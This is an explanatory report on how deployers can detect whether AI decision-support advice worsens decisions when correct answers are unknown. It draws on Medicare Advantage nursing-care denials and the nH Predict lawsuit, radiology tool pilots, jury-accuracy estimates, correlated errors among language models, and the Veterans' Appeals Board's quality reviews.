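# Detecting AI decision-support failures when no ground truth exists

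## Why AI advice is hard to check when the right answer is unknown

Decision-support software gives a person a score, a recommendation or a draft, and the person makes the final decision. Courts, insurers and hospitals use AI systems for this. An organisation using such a system (the deployer, as distinct from the developer that built it) needs to know whether the advice is making decisions better or worse. The standard test compares the system's output with ground truth, which is the correct answer to each case, known independently of the people and systems under evaluation. Many decisions can't be tested this way because nobody has that answer.

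Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its insurers require prior authorisation for many services, which means they decide before treatment whether to pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, reports nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024. Suppose a woman of 80 is ready to leave hospital after a hip fracture. Her doctor requests a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which costs traditional Medicare about $16,000 on average. An AI system recommends denial on the grounds that she can recover at home, and the insurer's reviewer agrees.

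To test that system for accuracy, the insurer would need old requests labeled with the correct decisions, but its files hold only what earlier reviewers decided. If the system matches those decisions 95 percent of the time, some of the matches will be cases where the reviewers were wrong. Following the patient doesn't reveal the correct decision either. If she goes home and recovers, she might have recovered faster in the facility, and if she falls at home, she might have fallen there too.

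### Counting errors

Appeals give some information. According to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general, 19 insurers denied 12 percent of requests for skilled nursing admission in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 120 denials, 22 appeals and 21 reversals.

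The table below includes whether each patient needed the stay, which no insurer can see. The column totals follow the inspector general's figures. The split of approvals and unappealed denials into right and wrong is invented for illustration, and every reversal is counted as correcting a real error.

| | Approved | Denied, appealed | Denied, not appealed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needed the stay | 840 | 21 | 29 | 890 |
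| Patient did not need it | 40 | 1 | 69 | 110 |
| All | 880 | 22 | 98 | 1,000 |

If approval counts as the action, the 40 wrong approvals are false positives (acting when action was not needed) and the 50 wrong denials are false negatives (failing to act when action was needed). Of the wrong denials, 21 were appealed and 29 were not. With 90 errors in 1,000 requests, the process is 91 percent accurate, but that single figure does not show that 50 of the 120 denials, or 42 percent, are wrong.

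Selection bias arises when the cases examined differ systematically from the rest. Patients with strong claims or a determined relative are more likely to appeal. An insurer that assumed the 95 percent reversal rate applied to all its denials would estimate that 114 were wrong, when the table shows 50. The appeal figures would be the same whether 5 or 90 of the 98 unappealed denials were wrong. No patient appeals an approval, so the 40 false positives never appear in the appeals data.

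### Four ways the truth can be missing

Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes radiologists who outline brain tumours on scans by several accepted methods and get a different outline from each. A radiologist judging a child's skeletal age from a hand x-ray may even give a different answer on another day. A tool's score then depends on whose opinion the tester picked. *Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons of AI with experts typically ignore this uncertainty in the experts' answers.

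In other cases, the right answer becomes known only later. If a radiologist or a tool calls a breast scan clear, a missed cancer can take a year or more to become apparent. By then, the deployer has made thousands more decisions with the same system or replaced it with a newer version.

A decision can also determine whether anyone observes the outcome needed to judge it, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only if the judge releases him. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases they chose to investigate. Waiting longer does not help here, because the missing outcome never happens.

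Finally, the checker may be unable to verify an answer even when it is settled, available today and open to inspection. A person with one afternoon may not have time to check a legal brief with 300 citations, for example, or a very long computer program. One remedy is to give the checker an AI assistant, although somebody then has to check the assistant's output too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which human raters used an AI that searched the web and supplied quotations to help them judge whether sentences were factually correct.

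Advice on the nursing-home request is hard to check for several of these reasons. Doctors disagree about who needs a facility, a patient's decline may take months, and if the insurer refuses to pay, no one can observe how she would have recovered there.

### Proxy labels

When the right answer is unknown, developers train and test a system on a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one people care about. Guerdan and colleagues write Y* for the outcome people care about, which nobody observes, and Y for the proxy. For example, re-arrest stands in for reoffending, a manager's reviews for job performance, and the cost of a patient's care for medical need. The gap between Y* and Y can cause harm on its own. A sick person who rarely gets to see a doctor has low medical costs, so a system trained on cost will rate that person's need as low. Guerdan and colleagues cite work that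 traced racial disparities in access to care to this kind of proxy choice.

The mismatch between Y* and Y is called measurement error, and it can affect any proxy. Four further problems arise only where the decision itself affects the outcome: selective labels, selection bias in past decisions, intervention effects, and confounding. Selection bias makes the problem of selective labels worse. Intervention effects occur when patients do well because they received good care, so their records make them look as though they had never been at risk. Confounding occurs when something absent from the data drives both the decision and the outcome. For example, a physician who sees at the bedside that a patient is frail may order more care, and the patient may do badly anyway. Care will then appear harmful in the data.

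Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test" to help find such problems. The evaluator imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then lists the worries that remain. In the insurer's case, a model that perfectly predicted past reviewers' decisions would reproduce all their wrongful denials, and its measured accuracy would be 100 percent.

For 11 months in 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues observed managers run into this problem in the radiology department of a large US hospital. The 23 managers, most of whom also practised as radiologists, were evaluating AI tools, five of them in full. One tool outlined brain tumours, one estimated bone age, one sorted chest x-rays by urgency, and two assessed possible breast cancers, one on mammograms and the other on ultrasound images. Their developers reported high accuracy, mostly as AUC, a score on which 0.5 is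 guessing and 1 means the tool ranks every diseased case above every healthy one. The reported scores were 0.989 for the bone-age tool and 0.93 for the mammogram tool, which was 0.11 higher than the radiologists' score.

All five then disappointed in pilots on the hospital's own cases. "The segmentation is atrocious!" one manager said of the brain-tumour tool, which had marked part of the scalp. Looking for an explanation, the managers turned to the labels. For bone age, these were the average opinion of three radiologists, and for chest x-rays, the diagnoses of four. For the mammogram tool, the managers found that expert readers had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, because the developers wanted people and model to work from the same input. No radiologist may do that in practice. (The accounts of this tool do not quite agree. A summary table in the 2021 paper lists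 biopsy results as its labels, while Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, describe a panel of radiologists who each looked at a single mammogram.)

The pilots had the same weakness. The hospital had mostly measured the tools against the opinions of one or two of its own radiologists, and when managers projected one of those reference outlines on a screen, the managers began to argue about whether it was any good. The poor results therefore show that the tools disagreed with local experts, but not which of them was right. The study also covered only one department and relied on observation and interviews, without measuring what happened to patients.

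The managers then went ahead with three of the five tools. For bone age and brain tumours, they thought their existing methods were so weak that a flawed tool might still improve on them. For chest x-rays, they accepted false alarms as long as the tool did not miss urgent cases. They could weigh these two kinds of error without an overall accuracy figure. The two breast cancer tools stalled. Biopsies and long-term follow-up provide a firmer standard for breast cancer, but the hospital would have had to pay for them and wait for the results.

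### Harmful influence

Even perfect labels would only show how well the tool performs, but a deployer cares about the decisions people make with it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) argue in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a medical AI tool's standalone performance does not show what would happen if a doctor had it as an aid. They define the effect of assistance as the difference between outcomes with and without it.

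AI advice has a harmful influence when people make worse decisions with it than they would have made without it. For a single case, let *a* be 1 if the person would decide correctly alone and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be the same for the person with advice. The net effect of the advice is the average of *b* − *a* over all cases. The harm in one case is max(0, *a* − *b*), which is 1 only when the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the advice.

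Suppose reviewers alone get 80 of 100 cases right. With advice, they correct 12 of their 20 errors but change 7 of their 80 correct decisions to wrong ones, which leaves 85 right. That is a net gain of five, but seven people received a worse decision because of the system. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens and colleagues, generalizes this accounting by defining harm as the benefit a person would have had under some default action but lost.

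*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) applies the idea of counterfactual harm to tools that give an expert a shortlist and require a choice from it. Such shortlists can raise average accuracy, but they do harm whenever the expert would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer. Data from two studies with human participants showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

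This is hard to measure because only *a* or *b* ever happens in any one case. A deployer that can tell good decisions from bad can estimate the average difference between the two conditions by withholding advice at random, but the comparison will show only the gain of five, not the 12 and the 7 behind it. To recover those two numbers, Straitouri and colleagues have to assume that a shorter list containing the right answer never misleads an expert who would have succeeded with a longer one, and no experiment can verify that assumption case by case.

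A baseline for decisions made without the advice is also hard to define, because people change as they use a tool. They may come to trust it too much, learn to ignore its alerts, or lose skills they no longer practise. A radiologist who has worked with AI for a year and loses it for a day is a different baseline from one who never had it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with such changes.

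An accurate tool can make decisions worse. A reviewer who reads the whole medical record might decide correctly in 90 of 100 cases, while a system is right in 85. If she stops reading and follows the system, five more patients in every 100 get the wrong decision. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that this can happen even when the person is rational. She weighs the value of further information against the effort of getting it, and the advice can be good enough to make that effort seem not worthwhile without being good enough to replace what she would have found. A deployer can watch for this by logging whether reviewers still open the record. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a different problem, in which the person and the AI draw on much the same information and the person mistakes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation.

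An inaccurate tool can be harmless. If the system is right in only 60 cases but the reviewer keeps reading the record and ignores its advice, she still gets 90 right. Bad advice may even contain something useful. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which participants could not tell poor advice from good. But when the advice was poor, those who chose a plan one step away from a recommended one picked the best treatment far more often than those who chose a plan further away. The estimate is very imprecise (an odds ratio of 48, with a confidence interval from 14 to 173) and comes from a secondary analysis, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

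Bad advice can do harm. In the experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was usually wrong made people more confident and less accurate, and almost none of them still declined to answer. Paying them for accuracy helped only partly. A deployer could not have predicted which of these results to expect from the tool's error rate alone.

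### What a deployer can watch

Without ground truth, a deployer has to rely on signals, which are observable quantities that tend to change with the error rate but do not directly measure it. One signal is appeal reversals, which are decisions that a reviewer overturns after someone objects. A rise in reversals can point to worse decisions, but only among people who appealed. Another is disagreement between experts who judge the same case separately. If they disagree, no single opinion can serve as the standard for that case. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if they tend to make the same mistakes.

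Counterfactual audits test how a decision would have differed if the AI's advice had been withheld, which they do at random, or if one detail of the case had been changed. They come closest to measuring influence, but a changed decision is not necessarily a worse one. Outcome tracking counts later events that suggest an error, such as a patient's emergency readmission after an insurer refused to cover a nursing stay. This method is slow, and the same events can follow a sound decision through bad luck.

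Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, will require deployers of high-risk systems to use the developer's instructions to monitor how the systems operate. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and eligibility for public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

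Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, generally at least six months, but it does not specify how to find out whether the system's advice has made decisions worse. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would lose them before most missed breast cancers were discovered.

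## Court records: estimating how often juries and benefits judges are wrong

A court almost never learns whether a verdict was right, but it keeps records of how people voted. In 1837 the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson used such records to estimate how often jurors erred. Until 1831, seven votes out of 12 had been enough for a conviction in France. The law then began to require eight, and he could estimate from the fall in convictions how many had rested on a seven-to-five vote. If jurors vote independently and are all equally likely to be right, that figure and the overall conviction rate are enough to calculate both a juror's probability of being right and the share of defendants who deserve conviction.

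### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, showed that a second opinion on each case is enough to estimate jury accuracy without vote counts, even if nobody knows which opinion is right. He used the presiding judge's opinion. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had asked American judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 cases that went to juries, and the judges agreed with the juries about 80 percent of the time.

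The National Center for State Courts, a research organisation, collected similar data in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Once the jury had retired to deliberate, court staff gave the judge a questionnaire, and before hearing the jury's verdict, the judge wrote down the one he or she would have reached (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005, *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*). Spencer had both verdicts for 290 trials.

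| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would have convicted | 17.6% | 64.1% |

Judge and jury disagreed in 23.1 percent of these trials (17.6 plus 5.5). Suppose each is right with probability *x*, and the errors of one have no connection with the errors of the other. They disagree if the judge is right and the jury wrong, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*), or if the jury is right and the judge wrong, which has the same probability. So

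2*x*(1 − *x*) = 0.231

and *x* is about 0.87. On these assumptions, the juries reached the wrong verdict in about one trial in eight. Kalven and Zeisel's data give 89 percent accuracy by the same calculation.

The agreement rate of 77 percent is only 15 points higher than chance would produce. If the judges and juries had convicted at the rates in the table but chosen which defendants to convict at random, they would still have agreed in 62 percent of trials, because both convicted most defendants.

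### When the assumptions fail

Spencer also derived a version of the formula that shows how much each assumption matters. Let *A* be the agreement rate, *d* the number of points by which the judge is more accurate than the jury, and *e* the excess agreement, meaning agreement beyond what independent errors would produce. The jury's accuracy is then

½ [1 − *d* + √(2(*A* − *e*) − 1 + *d*²)]

Setting *d* and *e* to zero gives the 87 percent above.

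The least plausible assumption is that judge and jury err independently. If a witness lies convincingly, both are likely to believe him, and their shared mistake appears in the data as agreement. Local pressures and prejudices can also affect both. Correcting for 6.5 percentage points of excess agreement would lower the jury's estimated accuracy from 87 to 82 percent, and correcting for 13.7 points would lower it to 76 percent.

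Agreement can also overstate accuracy when neither party influences the other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all cases are easy and both parties always get them right, while each is right in 70 percent of the hard ones. Each is then 85 percent accurate overall. They agree in every easy case and in 58 percent of the hard ones, which is 79 percent of all cases. For that rate of agreement, the simple formula gives an accuracy of 88 percent.

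The simple formula also assumes that judge and jury are equally accurate. If judges were 10 points more accurate, the estimates from the same data would be 82 percent for juries and 92 percent for judges, and if judges were 10 points less accurate, these estimates would be reversed. Spencer thought that judges were probably at least as accurate on average, since they know the law better and sometimes see evidence that the jury does not. If that is right and there is some excess agreement, 87 percent would be an upper limit on the juries' accuracy.

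The equation has a second solution, *x* = 0.13. Two parties who were each wrong 87 percent of the time would agree as often as two who were each right 87 percent of the time, so agreement data alone can't show which solution is correct. Spencer chose the larger value. Few people would object to that choice for juries, but it is an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

"Accuracy" also needs a definition. Poisson counted a conviction as correct if the evidence met the legal standard, whether or not the defendant had committed the crime. Most people would say that convicting an innocent person is an error however strong the evidence. Spencer's formula works with either definition, but the amount of excess agreement depends on which one is used. When false evidence persuades both judge and jury, they share an error under the everyday definition but may both be correct under Poisson's.

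The four courts do not represent American courts in general; the researchers chose Los Angeles and Washington because of concern about hung juries there. The judges knew that their answers would not send anyone to prison, so they might have ruled differently if the decision had been theirs. The method estimates an average, but does not identify which of the 67 or so disputed verdicts were wrong, or any of the errors on which judge and jury agreed.

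### When the second opinion comes from an AI

A deployer of decision support usually has the same kind of data, because its logs contain the AI's recommendation and the person's decision in each case. Suppose a benefits officer and an AI are each right in 85 percent of cases and err independently. They agree in 74.5 percent of cases (0.85² + 0.15²), and from that rate the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 85 percent.

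Now suppose the officer copies the AI in half the cases, chosen without regard to difficulty. In those cases they always agree, so overall agreement rises to about 87 percent. The formula now gives an accuracy of 93 percent, but the officer is still right in 85 percent of cases, because the AI's answers are right as often as her own.

The outcome is worse if the AI is less accurate than the officer. The last row of this table shows what happens if she copies half her decisions from an AI that is right only 75 percent of the time. All the figures are hypothetical.

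| Per 1,000 cases | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Accuracy by the formula | Officer's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides alone, AI 85% accurate | 722 | 23 | 255 | 85% | 85% |
| Officer copies half, AI 85% accurate | 786 | 86 | 128 | 93% | 85% |
| Officer copies half, AI 75% accurate | 694 | 144 | 162 | 91% | 80% |

Copying the weaker AI makes 50 more decisions in every 1,000 wrong. Because copying also increases agreement, a deployer that used agreement to measure quality would conclude that decisions had improved.

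The court study avoided this by collecting the judge's view before the jury announced its verdict. A deployer can likewise have officers record their decisions before seeing the AI's recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases. This takes extra time and removes only the agreement that comes from officers copying the AI. If the officer and the AI read the same misleading medical report, or if the developer trained the AI on decisions by officers with the same habits, they will still make some of the same mistakes.

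### Latent class models

Given enough data, latent class models can estimate wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately, which the simple formula can't do. The "latent class" is the unknown truth about a case, here whether the defendant is guilty. The model includes the share of defendants who are guilty and, for each rater, a false positive rate (the chance of convicting someone who is not guilty) and a false negative rate (the chance of acquitting someone who is guilty).

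In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a widely used method for estimating these numbers. Recent work on AI, such as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), still cites it. The analyst can start with a provisional answer to each case, such as the majority verdict, and count how often each rater disagrees with those answers to get provisional error rates. The analyst then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each defendant is guilty, giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable, and uses the new probabilities to recalculate the error rates. These two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing much.

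Two raters do not provide enough information to estimate their error rates. Their verdicts can combine in four ways, and since the four shares must add up to 100 percent, the data provide only three independent figures, while the model has five unknowns. Three raters provide seven figures for seven unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if the cases are divided into two groups that differ in the share of guilty defendants but not in the raters' error rates, which gives six figures for six unknowns.

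Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied this idea to 411 burglary and car theft trials from Kalven and Zeisel's data. They estimated that juries acquitted 19 percent of guilty defendants and convicted 1 percent of those who were not guilty. They estimated the judges' rate of wrongful conviction at zero, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so that estimate is almost uninformative.

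For the newer trials, Spencer used ratings of the strength of the evidence instead of dividing the cases by type of crime. Both the judge and the jurors had supplied these ratings in 271 cases. His preferred model put the juries' accuracy at 83 percent, compared with 87 percent from the simple formula. It also estimated that 28 percent of the defendants were not guilty, and that juries convicted a quarter of them and acquitted 14 percent of the guilty. Out of 1,000 defendants, that is about 70 wrongful convictions and 100 wrongful acquittals. The judges would have acquitted only 2 percent of the guilty defendants but convicted 37 percent of those who were not guilty. The standard errors on the wrongful conviction rates were 7 to 9 points, and Spencer warned that the estimates justified only further studies.

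All these models assume that judge and jury errors are conditionally independent. Among defendants who are in fact guilty, a mistaken acquittal by the judge must not make one by the jury more likely, and the same must hold for mistaken convictions of innocent defendants. Spencer's version is slightly looser because it requires independence only among cases with the same evidence ratings, but the assumption still fails when strong evidence happens to be false.

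Without ground truth, the model has to assume that only the truth can make raters agree, so that it can treat agreement as a sign of the truth. When raters share a mistake, the model treats their answer as correct and underestimates their error rates.

Spencer (2008) collected examples in which researchers could check such estimates against the truth. In one, researchers surveyed 954 University of Maryland graduates, using three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received low grades there. Among graduates whose registrar's records showed a D or an F, about a quarter answered the first question falsely, and about a quarter answered the third falsely. The latent class model estimated these rates at 2 percent and 1 percent. Many of these graduates presumably hid or forgot the same grade each time, and the model grouped them with those who had no low grades.

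Three hearing tests on 666 people gave a similar result. Their actual false positive rates ranged from 36 to 54 percent, while the model's estimates ranged from 13 to 31 percent. The estimated error rates in these examples were mostly too low, and Spencer proved that under fairly general conditions they can't be too high. A deployer can therefore take a high error estimate from a latent class model more seriously than a low one.

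### Errors that language models share

An organisation with few human experts might use several AI models as additional raters. This is cheap and provides enough verdicts, but it helps only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that two models often chose the same answer when both were wrong. This was especially true of related models, but it also happened with some that had no obvious connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a deployer can't count on newer models to provide more independent opinions.

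*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models answered one of its multiple-choice questions incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Two models guessing among three wrong options would match a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent of questions, but without an answer key, nobody could tell which model to believe.

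Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated probabilities for 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the models' training data made little difference. At that level of correlation, asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

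Suppose a hospital fits a latent class model to the opinions of three AI models and one doctor. The AI models will often make the same mistake and outvote her, and the fitted "truth" will probably be close to whatever their opinions have in common. When the doctor is right and the AI models are wrong, the latent class model will tend to attribute the error to her. Disagreement among medical specialists raises further problems, because the specialists' opinions are then the only standard available.

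### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

Many organisations measure quality by having their own staff re-examine a sample of decisions. A random sample includes cases that nobody would have appealed and mistakes in the claimant's favour. The result still depends on what the reviewers are willing to call an error.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides cases in which veterans dispute the government's ruling on disability pay or other benefits. A veteran can appeal the Board's decision to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. That court can reverse the decision, but it more often remands it, which means the Board has to consider the case again.

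For nearly 15 years the Board picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions at random and had full-time staff attorneys read them. When the attorneys found a legal error, they sent a memo so the judge could correct the opinion before the Board issued it. The programme's official goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that failed in court.

The programme selected cases for review at random, so reviewed and unreviewed cases were alike on average, and any later difference in outcomes would show the effect of the review. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a substantial benefit. Remand rates for the two groups were also indistinguishable, according to *New research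 finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works.

Throughout this time, the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent back about three-quarters of them.

These percentages do not directly contradict each other. The Board's figure covered all decisions, while the court sees only those that veterans appeal, which may be the weakest. A remand also doesn't mean the veteran should have won, because the court often objects only that the Board explained its reasoning badly.

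Two further results make it less likely that the choice of cases explains the gap. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by Ho and David Marcus, compares the attorneys with the court on the same decisions and reports that the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) notes that errors were about as common in cases that nobody appealed as in cases overall. The gap seems to arise mainly because the attorneys apply a looser standard, accepting reasoning that the court would not.

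A lenient standard would also explain why the reviews had so little effect. If attorneys pass 94 of every 100 drafts, they send memos about only six. Even if the judges follow every memo, the other 94 opinions go out unchanged, including those the court would later send back.

Ho and colleagues argue from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design because its two goals conflicted. A stricter reviewer would have given judges more errors to correct but lowered the accuracy rate that the Board presented to Congress. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other outside overseers. David Ames, who had run the quality review office, told SIEPR that the Board was wasting talented attorneys on "producing an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality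 problems".

Spencer had warned about this danger in his paper on juries. He called for more studies of how often judges and juries agree, but thought that using the agreement rates to reward or punish anyone could corrupt the rates. He gave the counting of enemy dead in wartime as an example.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a later version of the programme in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The Board based its accuracy rate on reviews by attorneys, who used checklists and looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". A suspected error counted only if most of the attorneys and the head of their office agreed. The judge could ignore the memo reporting the error, and the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors.

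In the 2022 financial year the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the new appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. From 2019 to 2022 the court remanded, in whole or in part, more than 80 percent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons were inadequate explanations by the Board. Board officials replied that the legal standard for an adequate explanation is subjective and gives the court wide freedom to send cases back. In many cases no court judge had examined the appeal, because the veteran's representative and the government's lawyers had agreed on a remand in mediation. Court officials told GAO that such agreements generally involve an admission that the Board made a mistake or needed more information.

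GAO could not confirm the arithmetic for some years. One official calculated the rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for 2019 and 2020, and when it reconstructed them from old memos and emails, the results did not match the rates it had given GAO. It also gave GAO two versions of its error records, and officials could not explain why the versions differed.

Changing the definition of an error can change the error rate even when the decisions stay the same. In a 2002 report, GAO calculated that the Board's accuracy for the previous year would have been 92 percent instead of 87 if the Board had not counted mistakes in the format of decisions.

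Since the audit, the Board has written down its procedure, assigned a second official to check the calculation, and begun to ask judges whether they will correct each error. It has also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", according to GAO's updates to July 2025. It rejected a recommendation to study whether different judges decide similar cases consistently, saying this could interfere with their independence. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, written by a former Board judge and covering data up to the 2025 financial year, finds that the court still remands about 80 percent of the decisions it reviews.

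The Department of Veterans Affairs, which includes the Board, now makes similar claims about automated work. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported in 2026 that the department credited automation with speeding up disability claims and improving their accuracy, which it put at 94.02 percent. This figure is for initial claims, which come before any appeal to the Board, and it may rest on a stricter review. But reporting accuracy to two decimal places doesn't show what counts as an error, or whether reviewers would be worse off for finding more errors.

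Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend reviewers who know the field well, have the respect of the people they review and are independent enough to find fault. These qualities are hard to combine because the people who know the work best tend to be close colleagues of those who do it. The same conflict can arise with an AI system if the team that bought or built it also grades its advice. A deployer could give some of the same cases to outside reviewers, without telling them the team's verdicts, and compare the error rates the two groups report.

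Agencies also need to test whether reviewers' findings change anything. In a recommendation also titled *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, urges agencies to check periodically whether their quality reviews achieve their goals. The Board chose cases for review at random from the start, so it could have done this every year by comparing the reviewed cases with the rest.

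## Nursing-home coverage denials in Medicare Advantage: what appeal reversals show

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, so the insurer keeps more money when members use less care. Prior authorisation is one way to limit spending. The insurer's staff check a request against Medicare's coverage rules and approve it, approve part of it (10 of 14 therapy sessions, for example) or deny it. After a denial, the patient can go without the care, pay for it privately or appeal, and the first appeal goes to the same insurer.

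Patients who appeal a denied stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay, often wait in the hospital for a decision. Insurers took about six days on average to decide these appeals, and 17 percent of patients waited ten days or more, according to *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, a summary of the inspector general's 2026 findings by the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group.

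### naviHealth and nH Predict

Some insurers review these requests themselves, and others hire contractors. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all nursing-facility requests in June 2024. It began working for the insurer UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought it in May 2020. naviHealth also works for rival insurers.

naviHealth reviews requests for admission, which is prior authorisation. It also carries out "continued stay" reviews of patients already in a facility, to decide whether the insurer should go on paying. Its software, nH Predict, makes forecasts about a patient from the records of similar earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the tool, lists the forecasts. They include how much function the patient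 will regain, how long the stay will last, how much help the patient will need afterwards and how likely a return to hospital is.

According to UnitedHealth Group, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, the only physicians or other staff who can deny care. In continued-stay reviews, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to next check whether the patient still needs the facility. The company says that medical directors do not rely on the tool to deny care, and that coordinators have not used it for prior authorisation since May 2023.

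The tool could still influence denials under this arrangement by affecting when a physician reviews a case. Suppose it forecasts a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. The physician may then decide to stop payment that day for a patient whose case would otherwise have come up a week later.

### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026) recounts his story and the lawsuit that his estate and others have pursued since November 2023 in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

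The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. They also allege that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Potter explains that the "90 percent error rate" cited online is this alleged reversal rate. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, reports that the plaintiffs separately claim that appeals reversed more than 80 percent of prior authorisation denials.

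naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days its tool projected, according to internal documents that the news site STAT reported on in 2023. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If managers enforced the target, coordinators had a strong reason to follow the forecast, even though the software had no authority to deny coverage.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents tell members that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, and the court will consider whether the company followed that process.

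The two sides then disputed which documents UnitedHealth had to produce. In its *Order* of 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board, records of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and files on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations. Some of this material goes back to 2017, before UnitedHealthcare used the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after. The court denied the plaintiffs' request for the tool's data, rules and source code, and for the medical guidelines behind it.

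The case was still pending in late September 2026. The verdict won't show how many denials were wrong because, according to UnitedHealth Group, the 2025 ruling dismissed the claims that would have required the court to decide whether patients were entitled to more care.

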